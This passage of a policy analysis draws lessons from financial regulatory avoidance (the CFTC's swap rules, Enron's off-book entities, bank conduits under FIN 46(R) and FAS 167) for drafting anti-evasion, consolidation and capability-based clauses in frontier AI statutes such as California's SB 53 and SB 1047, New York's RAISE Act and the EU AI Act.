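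The CFTC's enforcement director, McGinley (2024), in *Trends in the CFTC's Recent Crypto Enforcement Actions*, promised to use the rule again "where appropriate", but his only example was Binance. Another case in his speech shows why the agency may seldom need it. The founders of a trading platform called Ooki DAO had transferred control from a company to a large group of token holders, saying this would "future proof" the platform against regulators. The CFTC won with ordinary charges, such as offering trades outside a registered exchange.

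The other company, Falcon Labs, gave customers access to foreign exchanges without identifying them to the exchanges. Some of the customers were foreign companies that American trading firms controlled. The CFTC charged Falcon only with failing to register, and collected about $1.8 million. It therefore did not have to prove the company's purpose, but a broad reading of an ordinary rule can create as much doubt as an anti-evasion clause. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Falcon Labs* (2024), foreign brokers must now guess how much American ownership or staff makes a foreign customer count as American.

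### How the banks removed their guarantees

American banks trade many of their swaps through affiliates in London. Until 2013 the parent bank in New York usually guaranteed these contracts, promising to pay if the affiliate could not. That year, CFTC guidance applied many American rules to foreign affiliates whose parents guaranteed their swaps. But a footnote limited "guarantee" to explicit promises of support, so the banks asked their clients to sign new contracts without such promises.

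A derivatives lawyer told Levinson that by mid-2014 the five largest banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts. In January 2013 American banks traded over $1 trillion of euro interest-rate swaps with other dealers. By August 2014 the recorded monthly figure was $125 billion, a fall of nearly 90 per cent. Some American swaps markets lost 95 per cent of their volume in under two years. The banks were trading as much as before, but the data now counted their London affiliates' trades as European banks' trades. In some cases staff in the United States arranged a swap and then assigned it to the affiliate.

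People disagreed about whether this was evasion. Better Markets (2014), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called it an attempt to evade American law. The banks' trade association argued in a memo that regulators should encourage the change because it reduced the risk to the American financial system. The association also argued, according to Treasury & Risk (2014), that affiliates could now compete with foreign banks "on a level playing field".

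The banks had a reasonable case under the CFTC's test. Removing a guarantee changes who must pay if the affiliate fails, and the banks did it openly, with their clients' signatures. They also had a business reason. Executives told Levinson that European exchanges had begun to turn American banks away and that foreign clients had threatened to leave. But the exchanges and clients were themselves trying to avoid the American rules, so the banks' business reason arose partly from other parties' avoidance. An AI developer could similarly cite a corporate customer's preference for unregulated models as a business reason.

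The evidence on substance is mixed too. If clients had believed that the parent would let its London affiliate fail, they should have demanded better terms. Investors told Levinson that prices hardly moved, and only a crisis would have shown why. Perhaps clients expected a rescue with or without a written promise, in which case the risk stayed with the parent in New York. Or perhaps they had no choice, as one hedge fund's lawyer suggested after JP Morgan told his client to sign or find another bank.

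The CFTC wrote to the five banks in July 2014 to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. It did not charge any of them under Regulation 1.6. To do so, it would have had to argue that the banks had wilfully evaded the law by omitting something its own guidance made optional.

Instead, the CFTC slowly rewrote the rules. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reported that its chairman, Timothy Massad, proposed to cover the affiliates even where no parent had guaranteed the trades. In May 2016 the CFTC adopted a version of this proposal, limited to the collateral that traders must set aside. The new rule covered any "foreign consolidated subsidiary", meaning one whose results the American parent includes in its own accounts. A bank could not escape the rule by removing the parent's guarantee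 from a contract, and the CFTC did not have to prove why the bank had removed it.

The agency made a wider proposal that October but had not adopted it when the administration changed in January 2017. Its July 2020 rules replaced much of the 2013 guidance and created the category of "significant risk subsidiary". The category excludes subsidiaries that the Federal Reserve already supervises as part of an American banking group, so it does little about the affiliates that caused the dispute.

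### A model trained by a foreign subsidiary

An American developer with $2 billion in revenue wants to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It sets up a subsidiary abroad, which buys 60,000 H100 chips and completes the run in about 96 days. Engineers in San Francisco control the run. The subsidiary owns the finished model, and the parent sells access to it in the United States.

Suppose the statute applies to every model above 10^26 operations offered in its territory, wherever it was trained, and puts the duties on the company that trained it. The subsidiary has crossed the compute threshold, and an affiliate clause adds the parent's revenue to its own, so all the duties apply without an evasion clause. Adding one would let the regulator seek a further penalty, but the regulator would also have to prove a purpose to evade, much as with the seventh count in the Binance case.

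The clause becomes useful when the developer can say that it does not offer the model in the territory:

- The subsidiary might exclude Americans in its terms of use while the parent's sales staff help them sign up through foreign shell companies. A court could well find that this amounts to offering the model to Americans. The evasion clause would also reach the staff who organised it.
- The developer might keep the large model abroad as an unreleased teacher and sell Americans only a student that took 2 × 10^25 operations. The statute would then cover neither. An evasion clause could cover the teacher if the developer moved it abroad for that reason.
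- The developer might owe some duties before release, such as reporting safety incidents during training. If it says that it decided to enter the American market only after the run had finished, an evasion clause would let the regulator rely on earlier plans that show otherwise.

In each case the developer would probably have good reasons for going abroad, and the regulator would have to deal with them. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 194 million kilowatt-hours. Electricity that is 3 cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour would save $5.8 million, more than ten times the compliance cost that Yew and colleagues cited. Land, permits and subsidies might matter even more.

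American rules on foreign boycotts include an official example of such a move. The rules forbid American companies to take part in certain boycotts organised by other countries, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evasion* (2011) bans any action taken "with intent to evade" those rules. In the example, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, an American maker of machine tools decides it can no longer produce for a boycotting country, and its foreign subsidiary expands its own factory to supply that market instead. The Bureau does not regard this as evasion, because the companies have a legitimate business reason, whether or not the sales now fall outside the rules.

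That reasoning would protect a subsidiary that trains models abroad for foreign customers. It is less persuasive when the parent sells the model, or a model distilled from it, back home. In that case the AI developer still wants to sell in the market whose rules it has left, whereas the machine tools went to another country.

### What the intent requirement protects and what it rewards

An intent requirement protects a developer that goes abroad for cheap electricity. It also protects companies that unknowingly help a developer evade the rules, such as a data centre operator that rents out chips. These protections matter a lot if the penalties are large, because without them a company could be punished for an ordinary decision about where to build.

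The requirement also favours companies that leave no record. The CFTC had unusually candid messages from Binance, even though employees used apps that deleted messages. A developer with better legal advice would discuss its reasons by telephone. The five banks involved lawyers from the start and had an acceptable explanation ready when the regulator wrote to them.

Several things can reduce this difficulty. Recklessness is easier to prove than intention, since a regulator need only show that the company ignored an obvious risk of breaking the law. Deleting messages can also be held against a company. The court listed the deliberate destruction of documents among Binance's failures of supervision, under a separate count. A regulator can also infer purpose from facts outside the documents, such as a subsidiary having no engineers of its own.

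But a drafter can avoid much of the problem by requiring intent only for punishment. The CFTC made wilfulness a condition of both its rules, so it could not use either to bring the banks' affiliates back under American law without accusing the banks of wrongdoing. An AI statute could separate the two questions:

> (a) A person who directs the training of a model from this State has the duties of its developer, wherever the computers are and whichever company owns them. (b) No person may use a false statement, a concealed agreement or a company with no real activity of its own to escape a duty under this Act, if the person intends that result or recklessly disregards the risk of it.

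Part (a) covers the engineers in San Francisco regardless of why the chips are abroad. It also covers the unreleased teacher model, because the duties apply to whoever directs the training, whether or not the model is sold. Part (b) would penalise the developer only if it had hidden something. If it chose the foreign site for its electricity and said so, it would have to publish a safety framework but would owe no fine.

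The developer could still escape part (a) by moving its engineers abroad. That is a much bigger sacrifice than renting computers there, and few companies would make it to avoid the present state laws, though a licensing law might change their minds. The banks' experience suggests that work directed from abroad is harder to reach. Part (a) would have covered the swaps that New York staff arranged and assigned to London, but not those that London traders made themselves. A developer with a large, experienced laboratory abroad could similarly escape part (a) by letting that laboratory direct the run. If the parent then sells the model at home, the rule for models offered in the territory applies. If it sells only a student model, the legislature needs a duty based on either the parent's control of the laboratory or what the student can do.

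## Decide whose compute and revenue count together: consolidation after Enron

In 2016 the CFTC rewrote its rule to cover any foreign subsidiary that an American company includes in its accounts, relying on an existing accounting test. In this process, called consolidation, a company adds the revenue, assets and debts of an entity it controls to its own, even though the two are legally separate. An AI statute with a revenue threshold must also specify which companies' revenue to add together. The American accounting rules are a useful guide because companies found ways around them, and the rule-makers had to rewrite them after Enron's collapse and again after the financial crisis.

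### Enron and the 3 per cent rule

A company normally consolidates another if it holds more than half the votes. This rule works badly for special purpose entities, which companies set up for a single task such as owning a building or a pool of loans. The founding documents of such an entity often settle every important decision in advance. SEC staff pointed out in a report that votes then hardly matter.

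By the late 1990s, accountants let the company behind an entity (its sponsor) leave the entity off its books if independent owners controlled the entity, invested at least 3 per cent of its capital and kept that money at risk. The sponsor could lend or guarantee the rest, up to 97 per cent.

The energy company Enron used many such entities to hide debt. After the scandal broke in late 2001, a committee of Enron's directors investigated some of them, and its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes one, Chewco, in detail. Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI. Because neither controlled it alone, Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and agreed to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Without a new partner, Enron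 would have had to put JEDI and its debts on its own books, so it helped Michael Kopper, one of its finance employees, set up Chewco as the buyer.

Chewco's money came from three places:

- Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
- The remaining $11.5 million, 3 per cent of the total, counted as the outside owners' investment.

Enron could not find outside owners. Kopper and an associate put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million. The paperwork described Barclays' money as "certificates" that paid a "yield", so that the bank could treat it as a loan while Enron treated it as an owner's investment. Barclays also required $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI paid. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital.

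In November 2001 Enron admitted that Chewco and JEDI should have been on its books since 1997. The correction added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy within a month. Chewco was a small part of the problem. A court-appointed examiner cited by the SEC staff found that, without its financing techniques, Enron would have reported $22.1 billion of debt for 2000 instead of $10.2 billion.

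Powers and colleagues could not establish why Enron left the gap in Chewco's funding, because Kopper and others refused to discuss it. But another $6.6 million of real outside money would have roughly satisfied the 3 per cent condition, and Enron might then have lawfully kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off its books. The condition on control was not much harder to meet. Kopper ran Chewco, but he had transferred one of his holdings to the associate and accepted some limits on his authority. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have satisfied the condition. They also doubted that control by an employee of Kopper's rank would count as control by Enron. An AI developer could make a similar argument if one of its employees ran a nominally independent training company.

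### Whoever bears most of the expected losses

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3 per cent test in January 2003 and revised the new rule that December. The revised rule, FIN 46(R), applies to a "variable interest entity", one whose owners have too little money at risk to finance it or lack an owner's usual decision-making power, exposure to losses or right to profits.

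FIN 46(R) required the "primary beneficiary" of such an entity to consolidate it. Asset Securitization Report's *VIEs and CDOs* describes the primary beneficiary as whoever bore more than half of the entity's expected losses or, if nobody did, whoever received more than half of its expected profits. If nobody met either test, no one consolidated the entity.

The new rule brought many entities back onto companies' books. The accountant Thomas Ratcliffe gives the example of Dell, which owned 70 per cent of a customer-finance venture but had not consolidated it because Dell could not control it. Dell began consolidating the venture in 2003. Most companies accepted the change quietly, according to the magazine CFO, but the banks did not.

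Banks were worried about their conduits, entities they set up to buy assets such as mortgages and unpaid customer bills. A conduit pays for these assets with commercial paper, debt that usually falls due within a month, and repays old paper by selling new paper. Investors considered the paper safe because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. On the bank's own books, the same assets would have required capital (mostly shareholders' money) equal to 8 per cent of their value.

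Under FIN 46(R), that promise seemed to make the bank the primary beneficiary. To avoid this, banks paid an outside investor to take slightly more than half of the expected losses. Suppose a conduit holds $1 billion of loans. In 99 years out of 100 the loans lose $5.1 million, and in the other year they lose $495.1 million. The expected loss is the average, weighted by probability:

0.99 × $5.1 million + 0.01 × $495.1 million = $10 million

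The conduit sells an investor a $5.1 million note that absorbs the first $5.1 million of losses. The investor loses the full amount in either kind of year, so the conduit has to pay a high enough return to make up for it. The investor now bears $5.1 million of the $10 million expected loss, which is a majority, and has to consolidate the whole conduit. The bank bears the other $4.9 million of expected loss, but in the bad year it loses $490 million while the investor loses $5.1 million.

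(The real calculation was more complicated. *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007) explains that FIN 46(R) counted only how far each outcome fell below the average one, and that banks simulated as many as hundreds of thousands of scenarios to estimate this. The simple average is enough to show the weakness.)

Banks estimated the expected losses themselves. Mellon Financial had not come close to a loss on its conduit in 12 years, so its record suggested an expected loss of zero. "Clearly zero wasn't going to cut it with the accountants," the conduit's manager told *CFO* magazine. His team assumed that every borrower whose credit rating fell would default, and still estimated a loss of less than 0.1 per cent of the conduit's $1.2 billion. An investor would have paid about $1 million for a note covering most of that loss. Hedge funds were expected to buy such notes, according to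 GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle*.

### What happened to the conduits

FIN 46(R) changed banks' behaviour. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of this commercial paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. They also found that these banks carried out costly restructurings to keep their conduits off their books. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, report that Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. They cite an estimate that the notes amounted to about 0.1 per cent of conduit assets.

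In August 2007 investors became worried about American mortgages and stopped buying new paper, and the market shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The banks had to honour their guarantees, and Acharya and colleagues found that every investor with the most common type was repaid in full. If the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value, commercial banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion.

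The research also gives good evidence that banks used conduits to reduce their capital requirements. Banks with less equity relative to their assets had more conduits with the type of guarantee that reduced those requirements, but not more with a nearly identical guarantee that didn't. If the banks had only wanted a convenient way to finance loans, both types should have appealed to them equally.

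But accounting was only partly responsible. In 2004 American bank regulators excluded conduit assets from the main capital calculation, even for banks that consolidated them, and set a much lower capital requirement for the guarantees. The notes still helped banks with a second capital test, which used the total assets in their accounts.

Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their own books, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are limited evidence, but their experience suggests that a legislature can sometimes remove the benefit of keeping an entity separate instead of writing a better consolidation test. An AI statute does this when it imposes a duty on every developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue.

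FIN 46(R) was open to this kind of avoidance because "more than half" is itself a threshold. Lease accounting had already shown the same problem. Companies had to put a lease on their balance sheets if its terms crossed certain numerical lines, so they wrote leases that stopped just short. The SEC staff estimated that this all-or-nothing approach kept about $1.25 trillion of future lease payments off balance sheets.

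The loss test also caught companies that had no control over the entity. Sempra Energy, the parent of a California utility, thought it might have to consolidate seven small power plants because the utility bought much of their output. Sempra's controller told CFO magazine that when utilities asked such plants for their accounts, they either got no reply or were told "to go to hell". Another company had to consolidate independent dealerships whose leases it had guaranteed, and its finance chief then had to certify financial controls that he did not run. A loss test in an AI statute could have a worse effect, making an investor responsible for the safety of training that it has no power to change.

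### Power and a significant stake

FASB replaced the arithmetic in June 2009 with a standard known as FAS 167. Under FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), which put it into the accounting code, a company consolidates a variable interest entity if it has both of the following:

- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity

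A bank that chooses what its conduit buys has power over it, and a guarantee that might cost the bank $490 million is a significant stake even if the chance of paying is one in a hundred. Selling a note no longer lets the bank avoid consolidation. To do that, it would have to give up control of the conduit or stop guaranteeing its debts, and either would make the conduit much less useful to it.

FASB also told companies to disregard any term or transaction that has no substantive effect on who has power over an entity or who bears its losses. This substance-over-form rule applies without proof of a purpose of avoidance. Other provisions are more specific. Money does not count as an owner's investment if someone else involved in the entity lent it to the owner, a rule that would have disqualified most of the owners' investment in Chewco. Another provision covers an entity that does almost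 all its work for an investor with few votes but a large share of the losses or profits, because FASB expected sponsors to hand out meaningless votes. Non-profits are generally exempt, but a company that uses one to get around the rules loses the exemption. This limit is relevant to drafters of AI rules because OpenAI began as a non-profit.

Banks brought a great deal of lending back onto their balance sheets when the change took effect in January 2010. American banks consolidated more than $300 billion of credit card debt in the first quarter, according to *FDIC reveals impact of securitisation rule change*, and the card loans they reported rose by almost 70 per cent. Citigroup alone added about $137 billion of assets (Citigroup 2010). These figures overstate the effect of the power test alone. Most of the assets were in credit card entities, not in the conduits that had used expected-loss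 notes, and a companion rule, FAS 166, abolished an exemption that had covered many of these credit card entities.

The power test also has drawbacks. FASB left each company to judge whether a term is substantive. Companies can judge differently, and Mondaq (2009) pointed out that more than one might consolidate the same entity. When several unrelated parties must all agree on the important decisions, none of them consolidates the entity, because none has power alone. JEDI had stayed off Enron's books for much the same reason.

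### Affiliates, revenue and spending in AI laws

The AI statutes resemble the oldest of these accounting rules. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act define an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. This clearly covers subsidiaries. It is less clear whether it covers companies linked by contract rather than shareholding, because SB 53 does not define control. California's Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, which a contract could give, but for some purposes it requires more than half of the votes. A developer near the revenue threshold would argue for the narrower definition.

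Even when affiliates' revenue is added up correctly, a revenue test can miss a developer with enough money to train a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. That would pay for about thirty training runs at the American threshold, at the price Pistillo and Villalobos give. If the company trained such a model while it had no revenue, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing developer can be well over $500 million for months before the heavier duties begin.

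One advantage of using revenue is that companies already report it to tax authorities. Another is that a high threshold protects small firms, as the legislature intended. However, a test that also counts AI spending by a developer and its affiliates, like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would cover a company that has raised a lot of money from investors but has not yet sold anything.

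Spending is harder to measure. DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but it assumed that each chip rented for $2 an hour and left out all earlier research and experiments. A developer that owns its chips, or gets them at a discount from an investor, could report an even lower figure. A statute should probably value free or discounted computing at market prices.

### SB 1047 and corporate formalities

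California's legislature tried a different approach in SB 1047, which would have set out when courts should ignore the legal separation between affiliated companies. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue puts a model trained with $100 million of computing into a subsidiary with $1 million in the bank, and the model causes serious damage. Under the bill, the penalty for a first violation of this kind could be up to 10 per cent of the computing cost, in this case $10 million, which the subsidiary could not pay.

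The structure would frustrate collection of the penalty, so a court would have had to "disregard corporate formalities" if the companies had set it up purposely and unreasonably to avoid liability. The state could then have collected the whole $10 million from the parent.

California courts can already do something similar under ordinary company law if two companies are really one and treating them separately would be unjust, but they are reluctant to do so. The bill would have required them to do it in such a case, though the word "unreasonably" would have given them wide discretion to refuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and his veto message did not mention this clause.

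The clause would still be useful as a supplement to a consolidation rule in a new statute with large penalties. But it applies only to affiliates, so it would pose little risk to a developer that worked through an independent company.

### A lab with a tenth of the votes

A hypothetical lab with $300 million in yearly revenue owns 10 per cent of the votes in a venture, and three investment funds own 30 per cent each. The venture has $250 million in yearly revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The lab pays 80 per cent of the venture's $200 million compute bill, and the lab's scientists choose the training runs. The statute puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a court has to decide whether to count the two revenues separately or together, as $550 million.

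Under a voting test, the two companies are separate because the lab has only a tenth of the votes and no fund has a majority. Each company is below the revenue threshold, so the heavier duties apply to neither.

A loss test gives a different answer, at least at first. If the venture's losses come from failed training and everyone who pays for compute shares them in proportion to what they pay, the lab bears $8 million of an expected $10 million annual loss. That is a majority, so the court counts $550 million.

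But the lab can buy insurance. Suppose it loses at least $3.1 million on unsuccessful experiments every year and pays an insurer to cover the first $3.1 million of its losses. The lab now bears $4.9 million of the expected loss, the insurer $3.1 million and the funds $2 million, so nobody bears a majority. The funds share the profits about equally, so nobody receives a majority of those either, and no one consolidates the venture. Yet if a whole year's training failed, the lab would still lose about $157 million of the $160 million it had paid.

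The power test counts $550 million with or without the insurance, because the lab chooses the training runs and could lose a very large sum on them.

| Test | The lab's position | Revenue counted with the lab's | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | 10 per cent | None | No |
| Majority of expected losses, uninsured | 80 per cent | $250 million | Yes |
| Majority of expected losses, insured | 49 per cent | None | No |
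| Power and a significant stake | Chooses the runs and could lose $157 million | $250 million | Yes |

The test counts all of the venture's revenue, even though the lab owns only a tenth of the venture, because the revenue threshold is a rough measure of the resources behind a model. Counting only the lab's share would add $25 million, and a developer could avoid the threshold by selling most of its shares while keeping control.

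### Wording for an AI statute

It would be simpler for a statute to say that a developer must count every entity in its consolidated accounts. Auditors have already checked those accounts, and the CFTC took roughly this approach with the banks. For AI, however, the accounting test asks about slightly the wrong activity. Accountants look for whoever directs the activities that matter most to an entity's economic performance. In the lab's venture, that might be the funds, if they set the prices and negotiate with the largest customers. An AI statute is concerned with training and release, so it should name them:

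> (a) A person who directs how an entity trains or releases a model, and who could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from that model, must count the entity's revenue with its own. The person must also add together all operations that either performs on the same model. (b) Benefits include access to the model. (c) If several persons must agree on training or release, each of them directs it. (d) A term that makes no practical difference to who directs the work, or who bears the losses or receives the benefits, has no effect under this section. (e) Payments between persons whose revenue is counted together under this section are not revenue.

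Part (a) counts all revenue because revenue measures the size of an organisation. Compute measures a model, so part (a) adds together only the operations performed on the same model. If the lab performs 7 × 10^25 operations on a model and the venture adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is above the American threshold. Operations the lab uses to train a separate speech model do not count towards that total.

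The requirement of a stake excludes people who direct training only as a service. A consultant who earns an ordinary fee for planning a training run should not have to add a client's revenue to her own. Part (b) covers a developer who takes no money from a venture but receives the finished model instead.

Part (c) covers shared power, which accounting rules leave out. If the lab and one of the funds had to approve every run together, each would direct the training, and the lab would still have to count the venture's revenue. An outside safety board that could block a release would also direct that release, but its members would normally have no significant stake. The clause should not cover an investor who can veto only the sale of the company, since that is not a decision about training or release.

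The lab might respond by creating a committee on which the funds have a majority and giving it the formal right to choose the runs. Part (d) would let a court ignore the committee if it made no difference. The court could look at whether the committee has its own technical staff, how long it spends on each proposal, and whether it has ever rejected one. If the committee regularly changes the lab's plans, the funds do share control.

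Part (e) matters because companies in a group trade with each other. Suppose the lab pays the venture $60 million to use its models. The two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, but only $490 million comes from outside customers, which puts the lab below the threshold. Accountants remove such internal payments when they consolidate accounts. SB 53 refers to "gross revenues" but does not specify whether to remove them, and a developer should not cross a threshold merely because it pays its own affiliate.

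The draft would not cover every close relationship. A start-up may rely on a large company's money and chips while its own scientists decide how to train the models. The large company has a significant stake, but if it has no say over release either, its revenue does not count. This is probably right if the start-up has other customers and could refuse the large company's requests. If it works only for the large company, it may have little independence in practice. A legislature could borrow FASB's idea and presume that an entity's only significant customer directs its training, unless that customer shows otherwise.

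A company that has to count another's revenue needs to know how much revenue there is. The lab's scientists work inside the venture, but they may never see its sales figures, and the funds might prefer to keep them private. FASB excused companies that made an exhaustive effort and still could not get the information, but only for entities created before the end of 2003. For later entities, companies had to secure the information in their contracts. An AI statute could go further by requiring the venture to give the lab its revenue figures each year and penalizing the venture if it refused.

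## Reach models as capable as the regulated ones

Every clause drafted so far responds to an arrangement, such as a divided training run, a sham sale, or a subsidiary controlled by another company. A developer that matches a regulated model's capability through efficient training has made no such arrangement, so a court finds no evasive purpose and has nothing to undo. To cover that developer's model, a legislature has to add a second trigger alongside the compute threshold that applies based on the model's capabilities, regardless of the developer's reasons.

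### How far capability and compute have come apart

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months before DeepSeek's V3. In DeepSeek's published results, the two models tied on a broad test of knowledge, and V3 solved 39 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems against Llama's 23 per cent. The European threshold covers Llama but not V3, although V3 did at least as well on both tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

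The same thing can happen inside one company. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. Epoch AI's explanation was that extra training after pre-training had become a better use of money than a larger model. OpenAI does not publish its compute figures.

Distillation widens the gap further. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and its figures measure how much they collected, not how much their models improved. Training on that data would add little to a compute count. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, training a model of V3's size on all of them would take about 7 × 10^21 operations,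 or 0.2 per cent of V3's original run.

Even less compute can change how a model behaves. An analysis of SB 1047 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cites OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. The committee put those examples at about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked specifications.

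Compute thresholds also cover too many models. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and cites Epoch's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be ordinary by then. A capability trigger like those described in this section doesn't fix this problem, because it only adds models to the set already covered.

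### California's capability clause

The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the second test, which compared performance on the benchmarks that developers commonly use. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks.

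In effect, the threshold would have fallen without a new vote. If better methods let a developer match the 2024 model with 2 × 10^25 operations a few years later, the bill would have covered a run of that size.

The clause would have been hard to apply as drafted, though. Nobody had released a model above 10^26 operations in 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its model with a forecast. The clause also didn't define "similar" numerically. And it tied expected performance to the amount of compute, so a developer that distilled a rival's model could have argued that its own model's performance came from the rival's.

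In a letter of May 8, 2024, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), an industry coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice. The coalition also objected that small malicious models could be more dangerous than large ones. This is an argument for looking at capability, though the coalition did not use it that way.

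Founders and academics had a different complaint for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. They feared that the clause would eventually reach them. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, wrote on May 20 that he was considering changes to the definition to assure them that they faced no new duties. At a public meeting soon afterwards, he announced a cost floor of $100 million, saying, "We’re not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* (2024). The June amendment added the floor and deleted the capability clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024) links the deletion to the same worry, that the clause would catch smaller models as their general capability caught up.

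Before the amendment, SB 1047 covered a model that met either the compute or the performance threshold. Afterwards, it covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), objected: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations might already cost only $70 million. At that price, a model would need 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and almost 2.9 × 10^26 if the price halved. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* assumed a higher price and concluded that the cost floor made no difference at first, but it agreed that the law would weaken over time.

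Later that month the Assembly committee also removed an exemption for models whose developers could give reasonable assurance that the models had no hazardous capabilities. After that, capability no longer affected which models the bill covered. The governor then vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The clause Wiener had given up would have addressed some of that criticism.

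### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to define the technique instead of the result. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order* (Levi, Cruz Melendez et al., 2025) reports that the act's definition of distillation required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities".

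According to Lapowsky (2025) in Transformer, the legislature wrote the clause so that New York's rules would still cover DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way.

The clause probably would not have worked. The act's duties applied only to "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. DeepSeek's own estimate for V3 was $5.6 million, just above the $5 million floor, so it would have needed 18 such models to become a large developer. Its real spending was surely higher, but New York would have had to prove it. The state would also have had to prove that DeepSeek used a particular teacher's outputs and that the teacher was itself above a threshold, which its owner might never have disclosed. And since the definition required "similar or equivalent capabilities", a court would still have had to measure equivalence, and the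 act gave no method for doing so.

The clause did not cover efficient training at all. A developer that reached the same capability through better data, without any teacher, stayed outside.

Nobody seems to have given a public reason for removing this clause in particular. In her approval memo, Hochul criticized the bill as a whole for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her opening offer to legislators was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to City & State (2025), and SB 53 has no distillation clause. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the old text and begins with ten findings, none of which mentions distillation. The clause probably disappeared because it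 wasn't in the text that New York copied. "They just let China off the hook," said one of Lapowsky's sources, who had seen the governor's draft.

New York's regulator now has broad power to make rules under the act, but it probably cannot restore the clause that way, because a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it.

### Designation in the European Union

Of the three capability triggers, only the one in the EU's AI Act is in force. Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the strictest tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the compute threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact.

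The Commission can start on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It then considers the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is
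- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

If it decides to designate the model, the model joins a published list and its provider takes on the duties of the tier.

The provider can contest the decision in several ways. EU law generally entitles a company to be heard before an authority decides against it. After the decision, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess, but only once six months have passed and only with detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months, though the duties continue to apply in the meantime unless the court suspends them. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations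 can separately argue that their model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

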